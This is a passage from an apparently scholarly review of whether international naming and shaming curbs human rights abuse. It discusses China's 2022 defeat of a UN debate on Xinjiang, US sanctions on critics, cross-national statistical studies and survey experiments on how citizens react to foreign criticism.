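On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang, in western China, where most Uyghurs live, and found possible crimes against humanity. Western governments then asked the Human Rights Council to debate the assessment. Their draft did not condemn China or order an investigation. According to The Geneva Observer's *Refusal to discuss the human rights situation in China* (2022), it was among the shortest texts before the Council, and weeks of diplomacy and pressure preceded the vote.

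On 6 October the Council rejected the draft by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. According to Swissinfo's *UN body rejects debate on China's human rights record* (2022), this was only the second time in the Council's sixteen years that a motion had failed. FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (2022) lists China, which had a seat, among the opponents. Without its vote China would still have won, by 18 to 17. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar, Senegal and the United Arab Emirates also voted no, although the people concerned were mostly Muslims. Somalia was the only Muslim-majority country to vote yes.

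RFE/RL's *West Rebuked In UN Rights Council Vote* (2022) reports a belief that many developing countries avoided publicly defying Beijing because they feared losing Chinese investment. That is plausible, but the votes alone don't show why governments cast them. Some governments object on principle to the Council singling out any country, and some don't want their own prisons debated.

A vote the next day shows that being a great power is not enough to avoid scrutiny. The Council voted 17 to 6, with 24 abstentions, to appoint an expert to monitor human rights in Russia. The proposal on China had also received 17 votes in favour, but Russia, seven months into its full invasion of Ukraine, found far fewer governments willing to vote no. China was protected by its ability to get governments that would otherwise have abstained to vote against the proposal.

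China avoided the debate but still faced public scrutiny. The UN's assessment stayed public, and Amnesty International's *China* (2022) urged the Council to revisit the vote at the earliest opportunity. The defeat of the proposed debate also made news around the world.

### Leaving the room

The United States voted for the Xinjiang debate. "No country, no matter how powerful, should be excluded from Council discussions," its representative said, naming both the United States and China. The United States had left the Council in June 2018, complaining of bias against Israel, but had since returned. In February 2025 President Trump ordered an end to American participation again.

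A state that leaves the Council loses its vote there, so it can no longer use the method that worked for China. It also remains subject to the UPR, which is why the United States has had to boycott its own review separately. The boycott prevents other governments from questioning US officials in public and from obtaining promises they could later hold the United States to.

Withdrawal hurts an institution more when the departing state provides much of its funding. In 2008 the Bush administration announced that it would deduct its share of the UN Human Rights Council's budget from its UN contribution, because it thought the Council focused unfairly on an American ally. A small country could make the same protest, but withholding its share would have little effect on the Council's budget.

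### Penalising the critic

Powerful states can also punish the people who criticise them. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Its stated reason was the court's actions against Americans and Israelis. The sanctions freeze any assets a person has in the United States, bar them from entering the country and forbid Americans to provide them with money, goods or services. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, first, and by the end of the year it had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors.

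The court can issue arrest warrants, so an American government might want to weaken it without caring about reputation. The case of Francesca Albanese is closer to shaming. She is the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, an unpaid expert who can investigate and publish but cannot compel anyone to act. The United States sanctioned her in July 2025, soon after she published a report accusing companies of profiting from Israel's conduct. But the motives are mixed here too, because Washington's stated complaint was that she had urged the court to prosecute Americans and Israelis.

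Sanctions like these depend on financial reach. A foreign bank will often drop a customer whom the United States has sanctioned, for fear of losing access to dollars, and the customer can then lose digital services too. Few other states could do this to a critic living abroad. Sanctions may also discourage people who are never sanctioned, such as a junior lawyer deciding whether to work on an American case, though nobody can count the reports that go unwritten as a result. Sanctions can also backfire by bringing a critic far more attention than her report would have received.

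### What this does to estimates of shaming's effect

Studies of who gets shamed matter for measuring whether shaming works, because each data source covers great powers with a different bias.

Hafner-Burton's count of criticism includes the same kinds of Amnesty publication that Ron and colleagues studied. In those data, the United States receives a lot of criticism but has fairly little killing or torture inside its borders. Amnesty wrote so much about the United States partly because the country was powerful, but a careless analysis would conclude that the criticism kept repression low. Comparing each country with itself over time avoids that mistake. But when a country's repression score is already low, it can't fall much further, so a real American response to criticism could easily go unrecorded.

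UN resolutions have the opposite defect, since few of them target great powers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resolution cuts abuses by 20 percent in an ordinary state and has no effect on a great power. If 95 of every 100 resolutions concern ordinary states, the average effect is 19 percent. A reader who applied that average to China would expect a 19 percent cut when the true effect was zero, even if the study had measured the average correctly.

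In the UPR, gentle treatment can look like good behaviour. Governments accepted 96 percent of the mildest recommendations that Terman and Voeten studied and 56 percent of the harshest. Suppose two states both accept recommendations at those rates. One has many friends and receives 80 mild recommendations and 20 harsh ones, while the other receives 20 mild and 80 harsh. The first accepts 88 percent overall and the second 64 percent, so the first looks much more responsive to criticism, even though both respond the same way to equally harsh recommendations.

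All these data also leave out what states do to avoid criticism. In October 2022, China lobbied hard to prevent a debate that could not have bound it to anything. It must have expected some harm from the debate, whether to its standing abroad, to its authority at home or through stronger measures later. Researchers who count only adopted resolutions would record nothing for this episode, and might wrongly conclude that China's reputation had caused it no trouble. How much Beijing gave other governments in return for their votes is not public, so how much it was willing to give up remains unknown.

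## Cross-national studies of shaming and repression

Political scientists have studied the relationship between shaming and repression in large samples of countries, usually by testing whether a government shamed one year abused its people less the next. Some found that abuses fell, while others found that they stayed the same or rose. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers dealt with selection and what they counted.

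### More elections, no less torture

Hafner-Burton described her 2008 article as the first global statistical analysis of the question. She scored repression on two scales. One, from 0 to 8, covers killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, which she calls political terror. The other, from 0 to 6, covers violations of political rights, such as rigged elections. She counted shaming by three sources: Amnesty International, the press (*Newsweek* and *The Economist*) and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She also built an index from 0 to 3 that counts how many of these sources criticised a country in a given year.

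Her regressions relate a country's repression in one year to the shaming it received the year before. They control for its earlier repression, wealth and population, whether it was democratic or at war, and whether it had ratified the main UN treaties on torture and on civil and political rights. In her basic results, only one of eight estimates differed clearly from zero, and it linked more Amnesty publicity to slightly more terror the next year. Going from the least publicity in the data to the most would add only about 0.1 points on the eight-point scale. Because terror persists from year to year, sustaining that increase in publicity indefinitely would add about 0.4 points.

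Looking at each kind of terror separately, she found that criticism from several sources preceded more torture and more disappearances. Political rights mostly improved after criticism, but the improvement was statistically significant only in some further tests, such as when she looked three years ahead. Her figures support the claim that terror did not fall after criticism and sometimes rose a little, while political rights improved in some tests. This is weaker than the finding people often cite her article for, that shaming improves political rights and worsens terror.

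Hafner-Burton offers two explanations, and Nigeria in the 1990s illustrates both. The first is that some rulers use violence to cancel out the concessions they make to critics. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, jailed and killed his opponents. As condemnation grew, he issued a video and a book called *Not in Our Character*, organised rallies in his own support and held local elections, while terrorising people to keep them from voting. The second is that some governments cannot stop the violence, which seems to have been the problem for Olusegun Obasanjo, elected president after Abacha's death. He reformed the political system but could not disarm the ethnic groups whose fighting killed almost 1,000 people within months. Hafner-Burton says she cannot tell from her statistics which explanation applies where, and she accepts that shamed governments might have used even more terror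 if nobody had criticised them.

### When other governments join in

Murdie and Davis, in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), counted events instead of publications, using Reuters news reports to record who did what to whom. One recorded event is a demand that Human Rights Watch made of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. Their data cover more than 400 human rights organisations and about 130 states between 1992 and 2004.

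They found that shaming by these organisations did not by itself improve physical integrity rights, meaning protection from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. It helped when many rights organisations were present in the country, or when other governments, international bodies or individuals abroad also pressured the target, and it helped most when both conditions held. In *Shaming and blaming*, their summary on OpenGlobalRights, they conclude that outside pressure matters more than local groups, and that enough of it can bring improvement even in a country with no rights organisations.

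This fits theories in which criticism works by leading a state's partners to withhold something from it. The finding doesn't show how much the shaming itself contributed, because governments could have applied the same pressure without it. Governments may also prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to succeed. Even if we take the finding at face value, shaming seems less likely to restrain great powers, because other governments are often reluctant to criticise them.

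James Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) tests dependence more directly. Franklin examined 873 challenges to governments, such as protests, in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995. Governments that had drawn human rights criticism repressed later challenges less, but Kinzelbach and Lehmann report that this effect appeared only where governments were economically vulnerable, notably where they depended on foreign aid and investment.

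According to Kinzelbach and Lehmann, Murdie and Davis also tested economic vulnerability and found that shaming had the same effects on economically weak and strong states. Kinzelbach and Lehmann infer that most states care about their reputation and not only about immediate economic losses. The comparison seems too weak to support that inference. A small rich country has a strong economy but may still need its neighbours for trade and defence, so its response to shaming is weak evidence of how a state that could do without them would respond.

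### Regime type and mass killing

Hendrix and Wong (2013), in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, conclude that autocracies are more sensitive than democracies to shaming from abroad, even though citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that embarrasses them. They argue that foreign critics tell people less that is new in a democracy, where opposition parties and a fairly free press already report abuses, than in an autocracy, which lacks these sources.

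Other researchers have not found the same pattern. Hafner-Burton found no clear difference between how shamed democracies and shamed autocracies behaved. Murdie and Davis found that shaming could work whether or not the target was a democracy. It would also be rash to apply Hendrix and Wong's average to great powers and predict that China responds to criticism more readily than the United States, because China has far more power to retaliate against critics than the typical autocracy does.

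The results on killing also conflict. According to Kinzelbach and Lehmann, Jacqueline DeMeritt found in a 2012 study that shaming by human rights organisations and the UN made governments less likely to kill, while media coverage did not. In Hafner-Burton's data, criticism from several sources was associated with slightly more killing, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. In a 2012 study of genocide and the mass killing of political opponents, the political scientist Matthew Krain argued that shaming should lead those responsible to reduce the killing, to save their reputation and ease the pressure from other states.

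DeMeritt reasons that people ordered to kill may disobey because they fear legal or economic punishment, so shaming could work even if their leaders don't care what foreigners think. If she is right, shaming should work less well on the forces of a great power, because foreign courts can rarely punish a soldier whose government protects him.

### Why the results clash

The selection problem affects nearly all of these studies. In an invented example, twenty governments score 6 for repression, twenty score 2, and shaming lowers any government's score by 0.5. If critics shame only the more repressive twenty, those governments then average 5.5 while the others still average 2. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that shaming makes repression 3.5 points worse.

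Researchers deal with much of this by comparing countries with similar past records. But critics often know things that the data leave out. If Amnesty steps up its work on a country because a violent election is coming, repression will rise afterwards whatever Amnesty does, and some of that rise will show up in the regression as an effect of Amnesty's work.

Hafner-Burton tried to get around this with instrumental variables, factors that affect a country's repression only through how much criticism it gets. For terror, she used the size of a country's armed forces and how often it failed to vote in the UN General Assembly. The results pointed the same way as before, but she advised caution because these factors predicted shaming too weakly. The size of the armed forces may also affect repression directly, since soldiers carry out some of the killing.

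Measuring repression is difficult too. The older scales rely on yearly reports by the US State Department and Amnesty, and the standards behind those reports have changed. If monitors search harder and count more kinds of mistreatment as abuse, a government can get a worse score without behaving any worse. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that respect for human rights had improved over time, after allowing for these changing standards. He combined many sources into a single estimate for each country and year. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, prefers Fariss's measure to the older ones for this reason.

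Hafner-Burton's method removes changes in standards that affected all countries equally in a given year, but not changes that affected only the countries in the news. Suppose a police force tortures 100 people a year and monitors learn of 20. A campaign then brings researchers and journalists into the country. Torture falls to 80 cases, but monitors now learn of half of them, so the recorded number rises from 20 to 40 and a successful campaign looks harmful. We do not know how often this happens. Kinzelbach and Lehmann suspect that Hafner-Burton's data may be circular, and she herself names reporting problems as a possible explanation for her results.

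Researchers also define shaming differently. An Amnesty report, a news story about a Human Rights Watch demand and a UN resolution reach different audiences and carry different threats. Schoner counted rulings by a UN committee and compared them with measures of how harshly Amnesty and the State Department criticised the same countries. The correlations were 0.001 and 0.037, so countries with more rulings were hardly more likely to be criticised harshly by either organisation.

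Results also vary by type of right. *Women's rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women's rights* covers shaming by more than 1,500 women's organisations between 1991 and 2005. Kinzelbach and Lehmann report that the shaming helped women's social and economic rights more than their civil and political ones.

### A lottery for reviews

*International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025), a working paper by a Cornell University political scientist, handles the selection problem better. It uses the lottery that the UN Human Rights Council held on 21 September 2007 to decide the order in which states would go through the UPR. The Council drew lots within each region, so that every session would include a set number of states from each, and later kept the same order for further rounds.

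In the invented example above, a lottery would pick ten of the more repressive governments and ten of the less repressive ones. If criticism lowers a government's score by 0.5, the chosen governments average 3.5 afterwards and the rest average 4, so the difference between the groups is the true effect. A lottery balances the groups, on average, even on things nobody has measured, such as whether a violent election is coming. In Schmidt's data, the states under review in a given year closely resembled the others. The largest difference he found, in population, was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

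Some review dates were not random. The Council required 56 states that were members in 2007, or about to join, to be reviewed in the last year of their term. Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early, and Haiti's review was postponed after its 2010 earthquake. Schmidt argues that the rule for members does not bias his results, because the Council adopted it after those states had joined and it was unrelated to how they treated people.

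He then compared review years with other years in all UN member states from 2008 to 2020. He looked at respect for rights and at how governments dealt with past abuses, such as through truth commissions (official inquiries), and with political opponents, such as through amnesties, which usually free prisoners or drop charges.

| What the government did | Share of years without a review | Share of review years |
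|---|---|---|
| Granted an amnesty to opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Began prosecuting officials for human rights abuses, after a year with no such trials | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Set up a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Governments were also less likely to grant their own officials an amnesty for human rights abuses in a review year.

These are large relative changes in rare events. In the roughly 470 review years in the data, governments set up one truth commission, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate, so that finding depends on a difference of about six commissions. They granted about twenty-one amnesties to opponents, compared with about eleven expected.

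Schmidt tested how easily chance could produce such results by simulating 10,000 lotteries and calculating the apparent effect of each resulting schedule. The effects of the real schedule stood out from the simulated ones. In a stricter version, he left the dates of the 56 Council members unchanged and redrew only the others. The result for amnesties to opponents held up, but the results for trials and truth commissions became less certain.

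He explains the pattern with the sociological idea of reactivity, which means that people change what they do when they know someone is watching. During reviews, other states often call for the release of prisoners and the punishment of abusive officials, but they rarely ask for a truth commission. In the first two rounds of reviews, 503 comments mentioned impunity and only six mentioned a truth commission. A government can therefore win approval from its reviewers by freeing opponents or opening a trial, but it gains little from a truth commission, which might uncover evidence that critics could use at the next review.

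In an unusually direct example, Israel's delegation told its reviewers in October 2013 that a group of Palestinian prisoners would be released that night. Several states commended the announcement. But Israel described the release as a confidence-building step in its talks with the Palestinians, and the United States had helped to arrange an earlier release. The review may have affected when and where Israel announced the release more than whether it happened.

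Pakistan's case is more suggestive. At its first review, in 2008, other states repeatedly raised the impunity of its officials. In 2010 it opened nine trials of officials for human rights violations, up from two in 2007. It also granted an amnesty to rebels in the province of Balochistan before its next review, in 2012. The only recommendation it refused to accept at that review was one that pressed it again about Balochistan, torture and disappearances.

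### No detectable change in repression

Schmidt found no sign that reviews changed how governments treated people. He used Fariss's measure of respect for physical integrity rights and expert ratings of torture and political killing from Varieties of Democracy, an academic project that measures political institutions. None of these measures changed detectably in the review year or in the three years before or after it. He also found no effect on political participation or the freedom of civil society groups, although Hafner-Burton had reported some improvement in political rights after shaming.

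So a review apparently causes neither the improvement campaigners hope for nor the backlash their critics fear. Schmidt thinks this is because leaders can quickly free a prisoner or open a trial, but can't quickly stop abuse by policemen and jailers they barely supervise. Some abuse also comes from poor training or overloaded courts. He considers mass atrocities an exception because small groups of leaders usually plan them, but he expects scrutiny to do little to prevent them, since they tend to happen in civil wars or when a regime is fighting to survive.

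The lottery decided only when each state would face review. Schmidt could therefore compare review years with other years, but he had no group of states outside the UPR. If expecting future reviews makes governments slightly less abusive every year, his method wouldn't detect it. A review is also gentler than many press campaigns, so his result doesn't rule out stronger effects, good or bad, from harsher criticism.

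The reviews may also have changed only the timing of amnesties and trials, not their number. A government that planned to free some prisoners anyway might wait for its review to do so. Schmidt looked for a dip in the years around each review, which would suggest such a shift, and found none. But amnesties are so rare that a small dip spread over several years would be hard to see. He concludes that the evidence doesn't settle whether governments were trying to impress their audience or changing policy in a lasting way.

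The effects also depended on a country's courts. Reviews changed truth commissions and amnesties for opponents mostly where judges did little to restrain the government, and Schmidt found no such effect where courts were strong. He reasons that leaders can make a gesture at short notice when judges cannot stop them. But new trials of officials became more common even in countries with the strongest courts, which he had not expected. That result counts against Hendrix and Wong's suggestion that democracies are the least responsive.

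### Rulings on individual complaints

Schoner studied criticism of governments over individual cases. An optional addition to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights lets people complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts separate from the Human Rights Council. The panel decides whether their government has violated the treaty, but it can't enforce its decision. Schoner's sample covers 56 repressive states that allow these complaints, with 984 complaints through 2016.

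Rulings come about four years after the complaint, on average, and a government can't reliably predict when. This reduces selection bias, because the date of a ruling doesn't simply follow the latest wave of abuse. The evidence is still weaker than random assignment would provide, because the number of rulings depends on how many victims complain and how much help they get from lawyers and rights groups.

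A state's respect for physical integrity rights rose slightly in years when the Committee ruled against it over killing, torture or disappearance. Schoner found no rise when people merely filed complaints, or when the Committee rejected them. The rise came from cases in which someone other than the victim, often a rights group, handled the complaint. She argues that such groups publicise the ruling and send it to foreign governments and larger organisations. The Algerian families' association CFDA, for instance, has filed 15 complaints over disappearances in the 1990s, and takes its campaign to the European Parliament and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

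But the gain is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. The gain was no longer statistically significant when Schoner controlled for criticism from other sources and compared each country only with itself over time. That test used fewer years of data, so it could have missed a small effect. Al Jazeera reported in 2021 that Algeria had not implemented any of the 44 decisions against it. If that is right, some governments may improve their general conduct a little after a ruling without giving the victims anything, or the improvement in Schoner's figures may come from other countries.

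### Too few great powers to measure

Great powers make up a tiny part of all these samples. Hafner-Burton's terror scores begin in 1981, so the United States, China and Russia can account for at most 60 of the 1,828 country-year observations in her main analysis, or about 3 percent. If shaming had no effect on any of them, or twice the usual effect, her estimate of the average effect would hardly change.

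To check whether a few heavily publicised countries were distorting her results, she added a separate adjustment for each of six, including the United States, China and Russia. The results stayed much the same, which makes her average more credible for the other countries. But the check doesn't estimate how shaming affects the three great powers.

Her scale also has a ceiling. In 2000 China and Russia both already had the worst possible score for terror, so even a violent backlash there could not have raised their scores.

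Schoner's sample includes Russia, and the Committee ruled against it 34 times, more often than against any other country in the sample except Belarus, Uruguay and Uzbekistan. But her estimate is an average across 56 countries, of which Russia is only one. The United States and China are missing because neither allows its people to bring complaints to the Committee.

Schmidt's data include China, Russia and the United States, but only the American review date was set by chance. China and Russia were members of the Council in 2007, and its rule for members scheduled their reviews for 2009 and those of France and Britain for 2008. The United States was not a member, so its date was drawn at random. Because the Council kept the same order afterwards, that draw also determined the timing of later American reviews. Researchers cannot estimate how reviews affect the United States from a single draw.

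Few of these researchers tested whether a state's power changes the effect of criticism. Hafner-Burton and Schmidt both adjusted for wealth and population, but that only accounts for the possibility that rich or populous countries may be more or less repressive in general. Testing whether criticism works differently on them requires estimating its effect separately for stronger and weaker states. Franklin did something close to this for economic dependence, as did Murdie and Davis for economic strength, but they reached different answers. None of Franklin's seven countries was a great power. Murdie and Davis had a much broader sample, but most economically strong states are not great powers either, and cannot defy other governments as the United States or China can.

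## Experiments on how citizens respond to foreign criticism

A great power's own citizens might punish it even if its partners won't. Grant and Keohane thought that a very powerful state could ignore foreign critics as long as its public did not turn on its leaders. Cross-national averages can't show how the public in a particular powerful state reacts to foreign criticism, but researchers can test this directly through survey experiments with Americans and Chinese people.

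In a typical experiment, all participants read a short account of something their government has done, and a random half also read that foreigners condemned it. The researchers then ask all of them for an opinion. Random assignment deals with the selection problem, as the lottery does for UN reviews.

### Telling Americans about the law

Some experiments test the effect of international law without mentioning any critic. In *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), Geoffrey Wallace asked Americans whether they supported torturing people to extract information, and varied what he told them about international law. In 2014, Adam Chilton ran a similar experiment on solitary confinement in American prisons and found somewhat more support for reform among people told that the practice violated human rights treaties. *Strategies of Contestation* lists Wallace among the scholars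 who argue that international law affects public opinion directly.

Learning about a law could change someone's mind by making them fear a penalty, showing them what counts as a violation, reminding them of a duty to obey rules, or making the practice seem immoral. If fear of a penalty matters most, the effect should be weaker in a country where people don't expect one.

According to openDemocracy's *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?*, Americans' support for torture also depends on who is involved and how the question describes it. Kenneth Roth considers the home public the best audience for shaming, but he doubts that public opinion can rein in abuse.

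### Criticism over the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target for fighting climate change and imposes no legal or economic penalty for missing it. Many of its supporters therefore hope that shaming will make governments keep their promises. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested how shaming affects Americans' support for keeping such promises.

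In autumn 2018 they asked 2,884 adults to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Some respondents read that the government had then passed no new laws. Others read that it had passed laws to cut emissions by 5 percent, or by the full 25 percent. Half also read that "many countries said the US should be ashamed of itself" for doing nothing or doing so little. The table shows how many approved of what the government did.

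| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% | −1 |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% | −22 |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73% | 70% | −3 |

Foreign criticism had a large effect only when the government had kept part of its promise. Tingley and Tomz think critics can sway people in this case because people are unsure how to judge a half-kept promise. When the government did nothing, Americans already tended to think it was wrong, and approval was only 17 percent before any criticism, so it had little room to fall.

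A government can gain about 30 points of approval by cutting emissions by 25 percent instead of 5 if foreigners criticise it only when it falls short, compared with 9 points if nobody criticises it. But shaming also gives a government that will never keep its whole promise less reason to keep part of it. Moving from doing nothing to a 5 percent cut gains it 47 points if nobody criticises it, but only 26 if foreigners criticise it whether it does nothing or makes the cut.

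Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so even a Republican president would lose support in his own party. When the government had kept its promise in full, criticism lowered approval by 9 points among Democrats. Republican approval rose by 5 points, which is too small a change to support much of a conclusion.

The respondents were judging a policy, though, and Tingley and Tomz acknowledge that the effect on a politician's approval might be smaller, since people judge politicians on many other things. They also didn't ask about leaving the agreement altogether, which President Trump had announced in 2017.

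### Which reputation people care about

Foreign criticism can also influence people by making them worry about their country's reputation. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study what people mean by reputation. They found that the public cares about reputation, but that different people care about different kinds. Hawks, who are more willing to use force, worry that their country will look inconsistent, while doves, who are less willing, worry just as much that it will look belligerent and too ready to intervene abroad.

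A warning that a war is ruining the country's reputation may mostly persuade people who already disliked the war. Hawks care about reputation too, but they may conclude from the same warning that pulling out would look even worse. A leader who wants to continue the war only has to satisfy the hawks.

### American criticism in China

In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016, divided into three groups. The control group read nothing. The other two read a short news item in which a spokeswoman criticised the state of women's rights in China and said, "The Chinese government must improve the rights of women in China." She spoke for the United States in one group's version and for the African Union in the other's.

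American criticism made respondents more satisfied with women's rights in China. They were about 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to agree that those rights were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. The same words from the African Union had no effect.

Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights because researchers in China are not allowed to run surveys on more sensitive abuses and he did not want to put respondents at risk. He accepts that people might react differently to criticism over violence, since the abuse itself could shock them enough to outweigh any urge to defend their country. His respondents were also richer, better educated and more urban than the general population.

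The Chinese government has worked to make sure its citizens hear American criticism. Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011. In January 2012, it described in detail a Human Rights Watch report on forced relocation in Tibet, forced confessions and torture, although the report had attracted little attention abroad. State media mostly chose criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense, and ignored the far more dramatic accusation of "genocide" by Turkish ministers.

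If American criticism makes citizens more satisfied, the party has good reason to publicise it. Gruffydd-Jones has no direct evidence of what party leaders intended, but the coverage fits this explanation better than the idea that newspapers only repeated what readers had already heard.

### Backlash as a defence of the group

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that shame is a strong motive but often backfires. He expects anger and resistance especially when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local customs. Snyder, Terman and Gruffydd-Jones all explain this with group psychology. People take part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, often including their nation. When a foreigner says their nation mistreats people, they may feel personally insulted and defend it.

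In a 2013 study that Gruffydd-Jones describes, people who identified with a criticised group spent longer reading the criticism than others did. Someone who spends that time thinking of counterarguments may not only reject the criticism but also become more convinced that their country behaves well. Politicians can encourage this by presenting the criticism as an attack on the nation's prestige and sovereignty. Terman told UChicago News that leaders then gain support by standing up to foreigners and lose legitimacy by giving in.

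The Chinese results partly fit this account. American criticism had more effect on people with greater national pride. At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones told those who had read the criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. He then repeated his question, and the effect of American criticism had disappeared. This suggests that critics should make clear whom they are blaming. The repeated question provides weaker evidence than the main comparison, because these respondents had already answered it once and he did not randomly choose which of them read the extra sentence.

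General dislike of America does not seem to explain the reaction. If anything, people who liked the United States reacted more strongly, as did those who distrusted US policy towards China. When Gruffydd-Jones interviewed 100 people that spring, many said the United States made such comments only to attack China. Interviewees often thought the African Union was sincere but dismissed its criticism as hypocritical, given how women fared in Africa.

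Some researchers doubt that backlash is common. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They tested whether giving people evidence against their views strengthened those views. They found no sign that it did, even in conditions where theories of backlash most clearly predicted it, and concluded that backlash was much rarer than many scholars supposed.

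This seriously weakens one part of the theory, the claim that people respond to unwelcome arguments by reasoning their way to a more extreme position. It counts less against the claim that people defend their nation against insults, because Guess and Coppock's respondents read about domestic policy, not foreign accusations against their country. Still, their results are a good reason to repeat the Chinese study before relying on its finding. That finding comes from one survey with roughly 400 people in each group, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty.

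The American results do not suggest that people automatically defend their country either. Even Republicans, the group most sceptical of climate action, thought worse of a half-kept promise after foreigners criticised it. The results in the two countries might differ because of the issue, the critic or the political system. They might also differ because the Americans were judging an imaginary policy that few of them had defended, while the Chinese respondents were judging how their country actually treats women.

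Shaming can also backfire without angering anyone. Tingley and Tomz mention Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's argument that publicizing violations can make them seem normal. People who keep hearing that governments break a rule may come to think that breaking it is not serious.

### Friends and rivals

In Terman's relational theory, criticism from a friend does more damage and is more credible than criticism from a rival. Tingley and Tomz tested part of this in January 2021 with 2,878 Americans. All of them considered the 5 percent cut, and the researchers varied whether the criticism came from "many countries", only American allies, only non-allies, or both allies and non-allies. Criticism lowered approval by 13 to 19 points, and who the critics were made no meaningful difference.

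That result is fairly weak evidence against Terman's theory as it applies to climate policy, because countries that are not allies include neutral ones such as Switzerland, and respondents may not have been thinking of Russia or China. Gruffydd-Jones compared criticism from a named rival with criticism from a neutral organisation, not from a friend. Neither experiment shows whether Americans would listen to Britain about torture while ignoring China, or whether Chinese people would take criticism from Pakistan more seriously than from the United States.

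In several experiments, including Terman's (2023), people who learned of foreign shaming became more supportive of their government. Terman concludes that shaming increases both nationalism and hostility to human rights campaigners. Her results also suggest that a backlash may occur even when the critic is not a rival government. Albek (2025), in *The End of Shame?*, cites them as evidence that criticism from international rights organisations can cause one.

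Governments may criticise their rivals because it benefits them at home, even if it does no good in the target country. *How does shaming human rights violators abroad shape attitudes at home* (Bassan-Nygate, 2025) reports two survey experiments in the United States, which found that a government could improve its image among its own citizens by shaming other countries. The shaming also modestly changed how much citizens tolerated certain human rights violations at home. A president who condemns China may therefore win approval from Americans while making Chinese citizens more content with their own government.

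### When the government answers back

Real governments usually answer criticism. Albek examined 20 cases of shaming between 2003 and 2021, including the United States in 2004 and China in 2017. In 18 of them the government defended its actions, each time claiming that the abuse was justified, usually because it protected the country's stability. Eleven governments invoked their sovereignty, and fourteen attacked the critics' credibility.

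Tingley and Tomz tested two government responses to criticism on more Americans. In one experiment, with 1,160 people, the government admitted that its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more. Criticism of the 5 percent cut then did 8 points of damage instead of 22. In the other, with 1,214 people, the government told foreigners not to meddle and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States, and the damage was still 16 points. Defiance helped among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats.

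An apology may therefore protect a government better than defiance does, at least for a while. This works against critics if the government never keeps its new promise. Tingley and Tomz did not test whether the public would accept a second apology.

In experiments on the UN convention against torture, Brian Greenhill and Dan Reiter (2022) studied how Americans responded to criticism from rights groups and to a government's own messages. Albek describes the result as a backlash, in which criticism increased people's support for their government and reduced their support for ending the abuse. So Americans do not always respond to foreign criticism as they did over the Paris Agreement. Torture may be different because the government can present it as necessary for Americans' safety, while few people feel safer when their government breaks a promise on emissions.

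Albek ran her own experiment in the Philippines in June 2024, with 2,194 people. They read about an invented event in which police, on government orders, attacked peaceful protesters and killed two of them. Approval of how the government handled the protest was 7 percentage points higher among those who also read criticism from Amnesty International than among those who read only about the event, and support for the government was 4 points higher. This backlash appeared only among people who already supported the government at least moderately.

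Other groups read the criticism and then a reply from the government. When the government claimed the violence was justified, approval of its actions was 20 points higher than among people who read neither, and support for the government was 15 points higher. Appeals to sovereignty and attacks on Amnesty's credibility also raised support, though by less. All three replies worked even on people who initially opposed the government.

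Most of the 20-point rise seems to come from the government's justification, because criticism alone accounted for only 7 points. But Albek had no group that read the justification without Amnesty's criticism. A government can defend police violence whether or not foreigners object, and the justification might have been just as persuasive on its own. Her experiment shows that governments can persuade citizens after foreign criticism, but it doesn't show that the criticism made the justification more effective.

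The Philippines is not a great power, and most Filipinos know Amnesty as a foreign organisation. Albek thinks this explains why her results differ from those of several Western experiments in which shaming increased opposition to abuses. If she is right, American results may be a poor guide to how citizens would respond in China, and even in Asian countries allied with the United States.

### Who would have read the criticism

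Participants in these experiments are shown criticism that many of them would never come across outside a survey. If one American in five heard about foreign criticism of a partly kept climate promise, and each reacted as Tingley and Tomz's respondents did, approval nationwide would fall by about 4 points instead of 22. For this reason, Tingley and Tomz describe their results as the potential effect of shaming.

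People who follow such news may also react differently from those who don't. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19. He then compared how the criticism affected those who wanted to read it and those who did not. The less nationalist respondents were more likely to choose the story. He had predicted that nationalists would be keener to read it, perhaps because they enjoy getting angry at foreigners.

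The criticism had no effect on people who chose to read it. Reading it made those who would otherwise have avoided it more positive about their government and their country, but hardly changed their opinion of how China had handled COVID-19.

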